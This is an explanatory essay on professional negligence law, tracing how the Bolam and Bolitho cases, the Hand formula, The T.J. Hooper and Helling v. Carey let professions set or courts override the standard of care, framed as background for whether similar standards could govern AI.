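# Standards of care set by professional peers and judged after the fact, and whether they can govern AI

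## What malpractice law asks of a professional

Malpractice is negligence by a professional in professional work. A person is liable for negligence if they cause harm by failing to take the care the law requires. This liability is civil rather than criminal, so the injured person sues for money. Medical malpractice, which the British call clinical negligence, cost £3.1 billion in England in 2024-25, according to the National Audit Office's *Costs of clinical negligence* (2025). The report gives expected payments of £4.1 billion for 2029-30.

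All of this money is paid without any formal definition of competent medicine. After a patient is harmed, a court asks whether the doctor met the standard of care, the level of conduct required of a defendant. It learns what that level is largely from other doctors. English lawyers usually begin with *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, a 1957 case.

### The Bolam case

John Hector Bolam was a car salesman who had suffered from depression for more than a decade. In the summer of 1954 he entered Friern Hospital in London as a voluntary patient, and a consultant psychiatrist recommended electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), in which a doctor passes a current through the patient's head to induce a seizure. Bolam signed a consent form, and the first session went smoothly. According to *A responsible body of medical men* (2021), a history of the case from MDDUS, an organization that defends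 British doctors against malpractice claims, he received no anesthetic or muscle relaxant for the second. Staff supported his chin and shoulders, and a nurse stood on each side of the couch in case he fell, but nobody held him down. The seizure drove the heads of both thigh bones through their sockets, dislocating his hips and fracturing his pelvis.

He sued the hospital's management because the doctor had given him no relaxant, had not restrained him instead, and had not warned him that bones could break. The risk was small, one in 10,000 according to *Does doctor know best?* (Shuaib and Shuaib, 2009), but it was known, since six earlier patients at Friern had suffered a fracture during ECT.

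At the trial, Bolam's expert, a distinguished psychiatrist, called the lack of manual restraint "foolhardy" and said that he always warned his own patients of the risks. The hospital's experts sided with the treating doctor. Some thought relaxants and anesthesia were dangerous, perhaps fatal. Another view was that holding a patient down could itself cause injury. One consultant feared that a full account of the risks would drive patients away from a treatment they needed. The treating doctor knew that colleagues elsewhere used relaxants, but he had followed the technique he learned at Friern. Despite their disagreements, all the experts accepted that a body of medical opinion supported ECT with neither relaxants nor restraints, according to the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Glasgow's *The Montgomery case*.

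That point decided the case. The judge, Mr Justice McNair, told the jury that a doctor who follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of medical opinion is not negligent merely because other doctors disagree. He added that the jurors did not need to work out which practice was better. They expressed sympathy for Bolam but found for the hospital, and he received nothing. Doctors today give ECT with both an anesthetic and a muscle relaxant, so the practice Bolam's expert witness preferred did become standard, but that has no bearing on whether his doctor was careless in 1954. McNair's direction, now called the Bolam test or the professional practice test, is still law, and the UK Supreme Court applied it in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023).

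### Duty, breach, causation and damage

A claimant today must prove the same four things Bolam had to: that the doctor owed a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the harm was of a kind the law compensates. MDDUS's *Claim Guide* lists three elements and includes damage under causation, while Hempsons' *Clinical negligence* (2019), written by a law firm for dentists, treats foreseeability of the damage as a separate element. The claimant must prove each element on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not.

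A duty of care is seldom hard to establish in medical cases. *English law for the surgeon II* explains that surgeons automatically owe this duty to anyone they examine or operate on. However, English law does not oblige a surgeon who happens to be passing to act as a Good Samaritan.

Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of care, and it was on breach that Bolam lost.

A claim can fail on causation even when the carelessness is beyond dispute. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the public health service in England, warns in its *Advice for claimants* that a claim is unlikely to succeed if the patient would probably have come to the same harm under good care. Bolam faced this hurdle on his third ground, the missing warning. He had to show that he would have refused the treatment if warned, which is hard for a man in desperate need of treatment. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney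 Health Authority*, decided in 1997 by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, a senior registrar neither came nor made sure that a deputy came to a two-year-old boy who was struggling to breathe. The boy suffered a cardiac arrest and severe brain damage, and later died. The health authority admitted the breach, but his mother still lost, because the registrar's presence would have made no difference without a tube in his airway. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998) recounts that the registrar testified she would not have inserted one even if she had come, and that the trial judge found that a respectable body of doctors would not have done so either.

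Malpractice law compensates patients for damage, so a doctor who takes a reckless gamble that does no harm owes the patient nothing, though he or she may have to answer to an employer or a regulator. Where there is damage, the payment is meant to put the patient back as nearly as possible where he or she was before. The National Audit Office reports that compensation averaged £11.2 million for obstetric claims over a child's brain injury at birth that ended in damages in 2024-25. But injury alone is never enough, because the patient must also show that the doctor breached the standard of care. In the House of Lords' *Sidaway v. Bethlem Royal Hospital Governors and Ors* (1985), another case about a missing warning, Lord Scarman observed that English law had not accepted "no-fault" liability for doctors. Bolam therefore had to show a breach even though his injuries were terrible and the treatment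 plainly caused them.

The profession has the most power over breach. Doctors also testify about causation, but that testimony is about how bodies behave, and in principle they could all be wrong. When they testify about breach under the Bolam test, the court judges the defendant against the profession's own practice. Whether a profession's members can safely set the standard for one another, and whether AI developers have anything comparable, are both questions about breach.

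### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

Outside the professions, the ordinary standard is reasonable care, and the judge or jury decides for itself what care was due. The modern English version dates from *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which Lord Atkin held that people must take reasonable care to avoid acts and omissions that they can foresee would be likely to injure others. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) describes this objective standard as the care that a reasonably competent person would exercise in the same activity, whatever the defendant's temperament or experience. As exceptions, courts expect less of children and disabled people, and more of defendants who know more than most.

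Nearly every danger could be reduced further with more money or effort, so courts have to decide how much care is reasonable. The best-known answer comes from *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand wrote the opinion for the Second Circuit, a U.S. federal appeals court. In January 1944, a tug's crew in New York Harbor badly adjusted the lines on a row of moored barges, and the barges broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker whose propeller tore a hole near her bottom, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because the bargee, the man employed to look after her, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless in having nobody aboard.

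He reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A precaution is due when it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

P was high in a crowded wartime harbor, with tugs constantly moving barges in and out during short January days. Keeping a man aboard during working hours was a small burden. Hand found the owner at fault, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand accepted that a bargee could sometimes leave, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and he left open whether the custom of the harbor should determine if a bargee had to be aboard at night.

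The same reasoning applies to Bolam's first complaint, and a calculation shows why the case was hard. Suppose that the one-in-10,000 risk of fracture is the risk per session and that a relaxant would remove it entirely. The other figures here are invented. If a fracture like Bolam's is a loss of £100,000, then P × L is £10 per session. If the drug and the staff to give it cost £4 per session, B is well below P × L, and a careful doctor gives the relaxant.

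The hospital's experts feared that the drug could kill. Suppose it kills one patient in 100,000 and a death counts as a loss of £1 million. That adds £10 per session to the burden, B, because the precaution creates this risk. B rises to £14, and the relaxant is no longer required. If the drug kills only one patient in 500,000, the added burden is £2, B is £6, and the relaxant is required again.

So the verdict depends on a death rate that no juror could have known and on which the psychiatrists themselves disagreed. This is much of the argument for letting the profession decide. Berz sees the Bolam test as a substitute for weighing risks and precautions directly in fields that laypeople can't judge, where the court relies on the experts to have weighed them.

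Hand offered the formula tentatively, as something that might bring the idea "into relief", and put no numbers into it. English courts weigh much the same considerations, along with the social value of what the defendant was doing, and Berz calls the result a framework for reasoned judgment, not a formula. The algebra is useful for showing where two people who disagree about a precaution differ. For example, Bolam's expert and the hospital's experts could have agreed about how bad a broken pelvis is and still disagreed about the precautions.

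### Rules and standards, before and after

Before he wrote down his three variables, Hand reviewed about a century of decisions on absent bargees and found no general rule in them. He explained that the danger varies with the place, the weather and the traffic. He had a standard instead. A rule, such as "drive below 50", fixes its content before anyone acts, while a standard, such as "drive carefully", leaves someone to fill in the content afterwards.

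Medicine has both rules and standards. "Never give ECT without a muscle relaxant" would be a rule, and a jury could have applied it to Bolam's doctor in minutes. "Use the skill of an ordinary competent psychiatrist" is a standard, and applying it took a trial with rival experts. Bolam would have won his case under the rule, but it would also have required doctors in 1954 to give the drug to all their ECT patients, even if they sincerely believed it was more dangerous than going without it.

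Control can operate before harm occurs (ex ante) or after it (ex post). Medical devices are subject to ex ante control in Britain and the European Union, where they need regulatory approval before doctors may lawfully use them on patients. Berz notes that most diagnostic AI tools fall into classes that require review by an outside assessor. The standard medical example of ex post control is a malpractice suit. Bolam was injured in August 1954, and the jury heard his case in February 1957. No official had to approve the hospital's technique at any point before the trial. McNair had to remind the jurors not to look at 1954 through the spectacles of 1957. An ex ante regulator needs no such warning, because it does not yet know how things will turn out. The prospect of a lawsuit may make a doctor more careful in advance, but a court judges the doctor's conduct only after someone is hurt.

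Rules often go with ex ante control (before any harm) and standards with ex post control (after it), but not always. An assessor applies a standard ex ante when judging whether a new device will work reliably under foreseeable conditions, and a court applies a rule ex post when it rejects a claim because the patient missed the three-year time limit. Malpractice law mainly combines a standard with ex post control. It requires professionals to be competent, and the court decides at trial what competence required.

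Society trusts doctors with people's lives on these terms, without a formal definition of good doctoring. Some people see this as a precedent for AI, and the question is whether they are right.

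## How peer practice defines acceptable conduct

McNair told the jurors in Bolam's case to judge a doctor's conduct by what doctors themselves accept, rather than by a definition of good doctoring. A doctor "is not guilty of negligence", he said, if he acts in line with "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men" who have the skill in question. McNair did not use the man on the Clapham omnibus, English lawyers' usual example of an ordinary sensible person, because that man has no medical skill.

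McNair was restating old law. *Doctor Knows Best?* (1995), an article attacking the test, traces the idea back well over a century. In 1935, for example, the Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Canada, cleared a Vancouver hospital where a patient had caught smallpox. The court found it sufficient that the hospital's precautions were the usual ones in Canada and the United States.

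The closest forerunner is the Scottish case *Hunter v Hanley* (1955), in which a hypodermic needle broke while a doctor was using it and injured the patient. The judge, Lord President Clyde, saw "ample scope for genuine difference of opinion" in diagnosis and treatment, and held that a doctor is not negligent merely because colleagues would have reached another conclusion. *English law for the surgeon II* lists what a patient must prove under this approach: that there was a usual and normal practice, that the doctor did not follow it, and that no professional of ordinary skill would have done what the doctor did instead. The last requirement is hard to meet, because a doctor who departs from the usual practice can still win if some ordinarily skilled colleagues would have done the same. Clyde described conduct that is negligent, whereas McNair described conduct that is not, but they set the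 same standard, and the UK Supreme Court treats their two formulas as a single test.

### Applying the test

A court first identifies the defendant's specialty. Lord Scarman said in *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1984) that a doctor who claims a special skill must exercise the ordinary skill of that specialty. A cardiologist therefore cannot escape liability by showing that a family doctor would have made the same mistake.

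Experts from the specialty then tell the court what its members accepted at the time of the treatment. McNair used the word "accepted", which is broader than "usual", so an expert can testify that the defendant's choice was proper while admitting that they would have chosen differently.

Finally, the court asks whether the defendant's conduct falls within the range the experts described. *McCulloch*, the 2023 case in which the Supreme Court reaffirmed the test, shows how wide this range can be. Neil McCulloch died when fluid around his heart kept it from filling. A cardiologist had decided not to give him an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, because he was not in pain when she saw him and the diagnosis was unclear. His family argued that she should at least have told him about the drug. One expert said he would usually prescribe it even to a patient without pain, to reduce the fluid.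 Another saw no benefit in it unless the patient was in pain. The trial judge found neither view unreasonable, so the family lost.

The UK Supreme Court explained the result with an invented example. Suppose that there are ten possible treatments for a condition, and that responsible doctors can be found who favor each of them. The treating doctor thinks that only four are reasonable, and a responsible body of opinion agrees. The doctor must tell the patient about those four and may leave out the other six. It follows that a colleague with equally respectable support could offer the same patient a different four. (Whether to warn of a treatment's risks is a separate question, which English courts no longer leave to the profession.)

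The test sets a minimum standard. McNair told the jury that a doctor need not have the highest expert skill, only the ordinary skill of an ordinary competent practitioner. If the law instead required average skill, about half of all doctors would be negligent. The drawback is that a patient who received the worst care that any responsible group of doctors would accept has no claim, even if much better care was available nearby.

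Liddell, Skopek and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiating Negligent Standards of Care in Diagnosis*, find two separate principles in McNair's direction. The first compares the defendant with the ordinary skilled member of the profession. The second clears the defendant of negligence if some part of the profession accepts what he or she did. The choice between them matters only when doctors disagree. A court that uses only the first must then decide for itself what the ordinary doctor would have done, while a court that also uses the second must accept either side's practice. English law uses both principles. Australian common law and many American states use only the first, which leaves more for the judge or jury to decide.

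*Doctor Knows Best?* makes the related criticism that the Bolam test blurs the distinction between the ordinary doctor and the reasonable one. Doctors might ordinarily do something that no reasonable doctor should. The article cites a 1958 paper by the lawyer A. Montrose on whether negligence is an ethical or a sociological concept. If it is sociological, a court needs only to learn what doctors do and think. English judges mostly acted as if this were so for several decades.

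### When the experts disagree

The patient in *Maynard* probably had tuberculosis, but two doctors thought it might be Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was fatal without prompt treatment. Rather than wait weeks for a test that could confirm tuberculosis, they chose a mediastinoscopy, an exploratory operation inside the chest. The operation injured a nerve that serves the vocal cords, which is a risk of the procedure, although the surgeon made no mistake. The patient turned out to have tuberculosis.

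Both sides had respectable experts. The trial judge found the patient's expert more persuasive and held the doctors negligent. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, and the House of Lords upheld the reversal. Lord Scarman said that a judge's "preference" for one body of distinguished opinion could not establish negligence when another had given the doctors its "seal of approval". About a year later, in *Sidaway*, he said more bluntly that "the standard of care is a matter of medical judgment".

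Like Learned Hand in the barge case, the trial judge had decided for himself whether the precaution of waiting was justified, weighing the danger of leaving a cancer untreated for some weeks against the danger to a nerve. Under the Bolam test, the court need only determine whether a responsible group of doctors considers the decision reasonable.

*Ten years on* (Mulheron, 2026) confirms that English judges still cannot choose the better of two expert opinions on diagnosis or treatment. Under the *Bolitho* exception, they can reject an opinion only if it is illogical. Mulheron adds that the test does not require doctors to anticipate the contrary view or weigh the rival opinions before acting. So a doctor who never considered the alternatives may be as safe from liability as one who considered them carefully, provided that respectable colleagues support the doctor's actions.

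*De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995) is the usual authority on how many peers must support a practice for it to be acceptable. According to a summary of the judgment on the legal database CaseMine, the patient was in severe pain after a spinal operation. Her surgeon operated again to look for a compressed nerve root, although neither an examination nor imaging had clearly shown one. Her experts thought that exploring the spine without such signs was risky and unjustified. The surgeon's experts, who specialized in the spine, thought it necessary to confirm the problem or rule it out. The trial judge found that the surgeon had falsified his notes of the operation and lied about them under oath. The surgeon still won, because the false notes did not change the fact that a responsible body of opinion supported the decision to operate.

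The patient objected on appeal that this body was tiny and unrepresentative. The Court of Appeal replied that its reputation, respectability and expertise mattered, not its size. Lawyers usually quote the figures as 11 surgeons out of about 1,000, or about 1%, but the 1,000 are surgeons in the wider fields whose members might operate on a spine. Among surgeons who devote themselves to the spine, the same 11 might be most of the field. Medical Law Reports' *De Freitas v O'Brien and Connolly* (1995) accordingly lists among the issues whether spinal surgery had become a sub-specialty with its own standards.

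A court first chooses the specialty, and that choice can decide the case. The narrower the specialty, the fewer people it takes to form a responsible body. Those few people may well understand the procedure better than anyone else, but they have also built their careers on it.

### The American version

American courts came to defer to doctors as the profession rose in social status, Peters recounts in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (2024). At the start of the twentieth century, courts treated doctors like everyone else: following the custom of one's trade was evidence of care, but a jury could still find the custom careless. Doctors later gained legal privileges, including immunity from some price-fixing rules, protection from corporate competitors, and the power to set their own standard of care. Under this standard, called customary care, a doctor who does what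 doctors usually do is not negligent. In 2017 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a ruling that such care need not be scientifically tested or proven effective.

Unlike the Bolam test, which depends on what doctors would approve of, a standard of customary care depends on what they do. Hardly anyone knows how common a given practice is, however. Peters notes that expert witnesses often don't know what fraction of doctors would have acted as the defendant did, and that one physician-lawyer thought it would take a national survey to find out. Patients also differ so much that there may be no prevailing practice for a case like the one on trial. Many courts that officially follow custom therefore let experts testify that the care was "acceptable" or "appropriate", which is close to McNair's language. By 2000, about 40% of states had moved to a standard based on what a reasonable physician would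 do. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, under the American Law Institute's 2024 restatement custom informs the standard but does not determine it.

Taken literally, a standard of customary care would make every minority practice negligent. American courts avoid this with the "two schools of thought" doctrine, which allows a doctor to follow either of two respectable approaches. Peters cites a 1953 decision in which a federal appeals court, applying Pennsylvania law, approved the dismissal of a case because the experts disagreed about the best treatment. The court did not want a lay jury to settle "a medical question upon which the doctors are divided". In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court limited the doctrine to approaches supported by a considerable number of recognized and respected professionals. The surgeon in *De Freitas* might have lost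 under this rule, since his supporters were respected but few.

American courts also used to limit the peer group by place, under the locality rule. In *Small v. Howard* (1880), the highest court of Massachusetts held that a small-town doctor who had treated a serious wrist wound needed only the skill of ordinary doctors in similar places. The rule was fair to doctors who worked far from hospitals and medical schools and had no quick way to learn of new methods. But it also meant that a patient might have to find a local doctor willing to testify against a neighbor, and that a few doctors in one town could make a bad practice legally acceptable if they all followed it.

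The same court abandoned the rule in *Brune v. Belinkoff* (1968). An anesthesiologist in New Bedford had given a woman in childbirth 8 milligrams of a spinal anesthetic. This was the customary dose there, but expert evidence indicated that good practice allowed no more than 5. The trial judge had told the jury to apply New Bedford's standard even if the town's doctors were only half as skilled as those in Boston, some 50 miles away. On appeal, the court held that doctors should instead be compared with the average qualified practitioner, taking account of advances in the profession, though a jury could still consider the resources available to the doctor. By then doctors across the country had similar training, read the same journals and took the same specialist examinations. Most states have since adopted national standards, at least for specialists, and the economist Michael Frakes has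 used these changes to study whether malpractice law affects how doctors practice.

A national standard makes it harder for a backward town to excuse itself. It does not help patients when the whole country is wrong.

### Two reasons for deference, and the evidence against them

Peters reports two classic reasons for letting doctors set their own standard. One is that lay jurors cannot judge medicine, so the law should not let them condemn a practice that most doctors follow. The other is that the public can trust doctors to put patients before their own income.

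The worry about jurors dates back to at least 1937, when Missouri's highest court did not want juries "turned loose" on a method that the most skillful surgeons all used. A milder modern version of the argument is that a juror can more easily tell whether a doctor followed standard practice than whether standard practice was reasonable. That seems right, but it supports deferring to standard practice only if that practice is usually good, or at least better than what jurors would come up with after hearing experts from both sides.

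Peters argues that standard practice is often bad. Researchers have found that doctors can take as long as a decade to adopt a treatment, even when nobody disputes that it is better. Years after a major study showed that strict control of blood sugar reduces the long-term complications of diabetes, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of tests each year. One in five prescriptions is for a use that regulators have not approved, usually with no research to support it. Practice also varies widely from one community to the next for no apparent reason, and physical differences between patients presumably do not explain it.

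The finding on slow adoption most weakens the case for deferring to peer practice, because it removes the usual excuse that jurors cannot judge medicine. If doctors agree that a new treatment is better, jurors only have to believe the experts who tell them so. The other findings are weaker, since a treatment without formal research behind it may still be the best one available. Much of Peters's evidence is also old, with several studies dating from the 1980s and 1990s, and may not describe today's medicine well. He argues separately that jurors handle malpractice cases sensibly and tend to favor the doctor when in doubt.

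Judges and scholars once accepted that doctors could be trusted to set their own standard of care. In 1942 the law professor Clarence Morris thought doctors were more likely to do their best than cattle drovers, railroads and merchants. The Arizona Supreme Court relied on the same idea in a 1985 case against Volkswagen. It explained that doctors could set their own standard because they did so mainly to protect the public, while car engineers could not because they might be thinking of profits.

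Peters replies that medicine is now big business too. Some doctors are under pressure to skip expensive tests and referrals and to send patients home early. Others earn more by providing more treatment, and he cites the well-documented overuse of hysterectomies, heart bypasses and cesarean sections. A 1989 report to Congress found that doctors who owned a laboratory or X-ray facility ordered its services far more often than other doctors did. Cardiologists who perform invasive procedures recommend them far more often than cardiologists who don't perform them.

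These comparisons cannot prove that doctors act out of greed. A cardiologist may have learned a procedure because they already believed in it, and a doctor who orders many X-rays has a good reason to buy a machine. Legally, though, the motive matters less than the result. If the doctors who perform a procedure are also the experts on when to perform it, their custom will favor performing it, and when the law defines proper care by custom, the legal standard will favor it too.

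Peters's most disturbing example is the radical mastectomy, which can be explained without a financial motive. In this operation for breast cancer, surgeons removed the breast, the chest muscles beneath it, and nearby lymph nodes. According to Peters, doctors were so sure of its benefits that they prevented clinical trials for decades, and thousands of women were mutilated for nothing. When researchers finally ran the trials, they found that women lived just as long after less drastic surgery.

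These doctors may have been trying to save their patients, as the argument from trust says doctors do, but sincere people can all be wrong together. The doctors who would have testified about accepted practice were also the ones obstructing the evidence against it. A jury in 1950 would probably have done no better, since there was no clinical trial yet to show it. The case for deferring to doctors is strongest when they have tested their treatments, and the mastectomy shows that a profession can be very confident in a treatment it has not tested.

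### Innovators and laggards

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two standards deal with change. Suppose 100 specialists treat a disease the same way, and a better treatment appears.

| Specialists using the new treatment | Under the Bolam test | Under strict customary care |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The innovator is safe only if respected colleagues accept the choice as proper | The innovator is exposed |
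| 10 | Both groups are safe if each has responsible support | The 10 are exposed, unless they count as a school of thought |
| 97 | The 3 holdouts may still be safe | The 3 holdouts are exposed, unless they count as a school of thought |

A standard based on customary care is hardest on doctors who are first to try something new. Peters says that courts have found ways to protect well-supervised clinical trials, but a doctor who tries something new in ordinary practice takes a legal risk, even if good science supports it. The Bolam test is more lenient because it requires only that some colleagues approve of what the doctor did, not that most do the same. Even so, a doctor who is far ahead of the profession may struggle to find colleagues who approve.

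Both standards are lenient toward doctors who are late to adopt a new treatment, as long as enough of their peers are also late. When only 10 of the 100 have switched, a patient harmed by the old treatment has no claim against any of the other 90, however clear the evidence has become. English courts have also given doctors time to learn of new findings. In *Crawford v Board of Governors of Charing Cross Hospital* (1953), an anesthetist kept a patient's arm in a position that injured the nerves. An article in *The Lancet* had warned of this danger six months earlier, but the court cleared him because no doctor can read every article.

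McNair set a limit when he directed the jury in Bolam's trial. A doctor may not stubbornly carry on with an old technique once practically all informed opinion has turned against it, as a surgeon who still refused to believe in antiseptics would. But after *De Freitas*, a few respected doctors who still support the technique may be enough to show that opinion has not turned completely. In the United States, university physicians have often complained to Peters that it was legally safer to follow their peers in using methods that science had discredited than to abandon those methods.

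## When a court may overrule the profession

Other businesses get less protection than doctors when they are slow to change. A company that failed to take a precaution cannot escape liability merely by showing that its competitors failed to take it too. The classic American authority is Learned Hand's 1932 opinion for the Second Circuit in *The T.J. Hooper*.

### Tugs without radios

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges up the coast toward New York. Around midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale rose the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey.

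The weather bureau broadcast a forecast every morning and evening. Four other tows took shelter at the breakwater, partly because of the morning forecast. The evening forecast was worse. The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* heard neither, because their radios were out of order. The radios were the masters' own and "partly a toy", and the tugs' owner neither supplied nor checked them. The master of the *Montrose* said he would certainly have taken shelter if he had received a forecast like the evening one.

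The owner could point out that only one company on the coast routinely equipped its tugs with radios. Hand rejected this defense. Reasonable care is usually what people in a trade already do, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so no trade may set its own test. Courts "must in the end say what is required". A radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, while a half-mile string of heavy barges could do little to avoid damage in a storm. In the terms of Hand's later formula, the burden of carrying a radio was small and the expected loss without one was large.

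Hand sided with the careful part of the trade against the careless part, which is easier than inventing a precaution that nobody uses. He did not have to overrule a whole industry, though lawyers remember the case that way. He found "no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not. When some members of a trade have thought a device necessary, he wrote, a court can at least say that they were right and the others "too slack". He also had the evidence of the masters who took shelter, and he remarked that courts seldom get such impartial expert opinion, confirmed by what the experts did at the time.

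Under the Bolam test, an English judge may not find a doctor negligent merely by preferring one respected body of medical opinion to another. If that test had applied to the tug owners in The T.J. Hooper, they could have defeated the claim by showing that a few respected owners saw no need for radios. A leading American treatise, quoted by Peters, describes doctors' power to set their own standard as a privilege "usually emphatically denied to other groups".

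The privilege was never complete. Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons*, describes two situations in which American juries could already condemn a customary medical practice. The first is when other doctors testify that the custom is faulty. In 1962, for example, a Louisiana court held a radiologist liable for not checking a patient's records before treatment. Omitting the check was customary, but other doctors said that the custom went against their training. The second is when the mistake is obvious to anyone. Surgeons customarily relied on nurses to count the sponges used in an operation, but a jury could still find a surgeon negligent if a sponge stayed inside the patient. Jurors don't have to work out for themselves what good medicine is in either situation, because doctors tell them or the mistake is obvious.

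### Opinions that fail logical analysis

English courts developed their own exception. In *Hucks v Cole* (1968), a doctor knew that the septic areas on a patient's skin contained organisms that could lead to septicemia (blood poisoning), but he did not give her penicillin. Several distinguished doctors testified that they would not have given it either. The trial judge nevertheless found the doctor negligent, and the Court of Appeal agreed. *The Bolam Test Lives On* quotes Lord Justice Sachs, who said that when doctors knowingly run a risk of grave danger, however small, the court must "anxiously examine" this gap in their practice, particularly if they could avoid the risk easily and cheaply. If their reasons have no proper basis, the court must say so. Sachs's reasoning is close to Hand's about radios.

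In *Bolitho*, the House of Lords turned this into a general principle. The health authority had admitted that the registrar should have come to two-year-old Patrick Bolitho, but even if she had come, she would not have intubated him (put a tube into his airway). His mother therefore had to prove that not intubating him would itself have been negligent. The court used the Bolam test, which is normally about breach, to decide causation.

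Patrick had two episodes in which he turned white and struggled to breathe. The mother's five experts said any competent doctor would have intubated him after the second, because he was heading for respiratory failure. The authority's three experts said his symptoms did not fit such a decline. He had seemed to recover quickly after the first episode, and the judge found that the nurses' account of his behavior supported the authority's experts on this point. The leading witness on each side was a specialist from a major children's hospital.

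The trial judge thought the mother's argument was strong. Intubation seemed the safe option for a child who might stop breathing again, and he found it hard to see the logic of not doing it. But he decided for the authority because he thought that accepting the argument would mean substituting his own views for the experts'.

Lord Browne-Wilkinson, giving the judgment of the House of Lords, said that judges can reject expert opinion. In a passage quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, he explained that a doctor can be liable despite professional support if the judge is not satisfied that the supporting opinion is "reasonable or responsible". Even eminent and sincere experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion, and their opinion must withstand "logical analysis".

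He then made the power very narrow. In the vast majority of cases, he said, the fact that distinguished experts hold an opinion shows that it is reasonable. A judge will "very seldom" be right to conclude otherwise, and must be satisfied that the opinion cannot be logically supported at all. The authority's experts easily passed this test, because to intubate Patrick, doctors would have had to anesthetize him and put him on a ventilator, which is distressing for a small child and has its own risks.

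The main difference between *Hucks* and *Bolitho* is how burdensome the precaution was. Intubation was not as simple as giving penicillin. However, as *The Bolam Test Lives On* points out, the danger to Patrick was also more immediate, and a greater danger can justify a more burdensome precaution. A judge free to weigh the danger against the burden could have decided *Bolitho* either way.

The same article criticizes the Lords for limiting judges' freedom to choose between experts. A judge who preferred the mother's experts would not have been relying on his own medical opinion, because five specialists agreed with him, and judges in most other cases routinely choose between rival witnesses. The best reply is that a judge may simply prefer the side with the better advocate. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, for example, thought the mother's lawyer might have prompted the trial judge's doubts.

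Lord Browne-Wilkinson cited only two examples of courts rejecting a profession's opinion. One was *Hucks*. The other, from Hong Kong, concerned the working practices of lawyers, which judges understand well because they are lawyers themselves. After the Court of Appeal's decision in *Bolitho*, the medical law scholars Kennedy and Grubb had already described the patient's task as very onerous, "perhaps impossibly" so.

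The exception rarely helps patients, because a good specialist can nearly always give a coherent reason for what the specialty does. Two experts can also both reason well while disagreeing about how likely a complication is. Logical analysis can expose a practice that has no sensible reason behind it, but it does little about one that is sensibly reasoned and wrong. The surgeons who performed radical mastectomies, for example, could have explained logically why removing more tissue should remove more of the cancer.

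### The glaucoma case

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington went much further than *Bolitho*. Two ophthalmologists fitted Barbara Helling with contact lenses for nearsightedness in 1959. From 1963, she returned repeatedly with what they took to be irritation from the lenses. In October 1968, when she was 32, one of them measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure damages the optic nerve. She had permanently lost almost all of her peripheral vision. He thought she had probably had the disease for at least ten years.

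Experts on both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because the disease was rare at that age. According to the testimony, it affected about one in 25,000 people under 40, or fewer, but 2% to 3% of people over 40, which makes it at least 500 times as common in the older group.

The jury found for the doctors, and an appeal court upheld the verdict. The state's highest court reversed the decision and held that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law, leaving only the damages to be decided. The justices quoted Hand's passage about a calling that lags behind. They described the pressure test as simple, harmless and "relatively inexpensive", and wrote that the one patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as patients over 40.

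The opinion gives no price for the test and does not mention the Hand formula. Like the formula, it compares a small burden with a grave loss, but it leaves out the probability of that loss. If one patient in 25,000 is entitled to the same protection as one in 40, the odds no longer matter, and a doctor would have to guard against every serious disease for which there is a cheap test.

A calculation shows what the court would have needed to know. Suppose that the test costs $5 and that losing one's sight this way is a loss of $200,000. Both figures are invented, but the incidence of one in 25,000 patients comes from the case. The expected loss is $8 per patient, so the test is worth giving. Now suppose that 2% of patients have raised pressure without glaucoma and that each needs $50 of further tests. This raises the average cost to $6 per patient. If the test also misses half of all cases,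 it prevents only $4 of loss per patient and is no longer worth giving.

| Patients and assumptions | Burden per patient (B) | Expected loss prevented (P × L) | Test required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, perfect test | $5 | $8 | Yes |
| Under 40, false alarms | $6 | $8 | Yes |
| Under 40, false alarms and missed cases | $6 | $4 | No |
| Over 40, false alarms and missed cases | $6 | $2,500 | Yes |

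The test is worth giving to patients over 40 on almost any assumptions, but for younger patients that depends on its price and accuracy. A cheaper test would reverse the result in the third row, and having to repeat the test every few years would weaken the case for it, but the court had no figures for any of this.

The court also oversimplified the test, stating that it involved no judgment and would leave no doubt about whether a patient had glaucoma. Peizer cites ophthalmologists who disagreed. Some people with normal pressure have the disease and some with high pressure do not, so a high reading only means the doctor should do more tests, such as examining the optic disc and the field of vision. The instrument can also scratch the cornea.

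Peizer adds that many other tests fit the court's description, including blood counts, urine tests and electrocardiograms, and that doctors cannot give all of them to every patient. The year before *Helling*, Wisconsin's highest court held that a 1% chance of a bad reaction to a drug, 250 times the risk in *Helling*, was too remote to make a doctor liable.

These criticisms do not prove that the ophthalmologists were right. No expert gave the court a calculation showing that testing younger patients would cost more than it was worth. The rarity of the disease was also not a complete argument against testing when the test was cheap and the blindness permanent, so the justices had reason to be suspicious. But in *The T.J. Hooper*, part of the trade already used radios, whereas in *Helling* no expert on either side said that the profession's standard was too low. The court had to do the medical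 reasoning itself, and it made mistakes that an ophthalmologist could have corrected.

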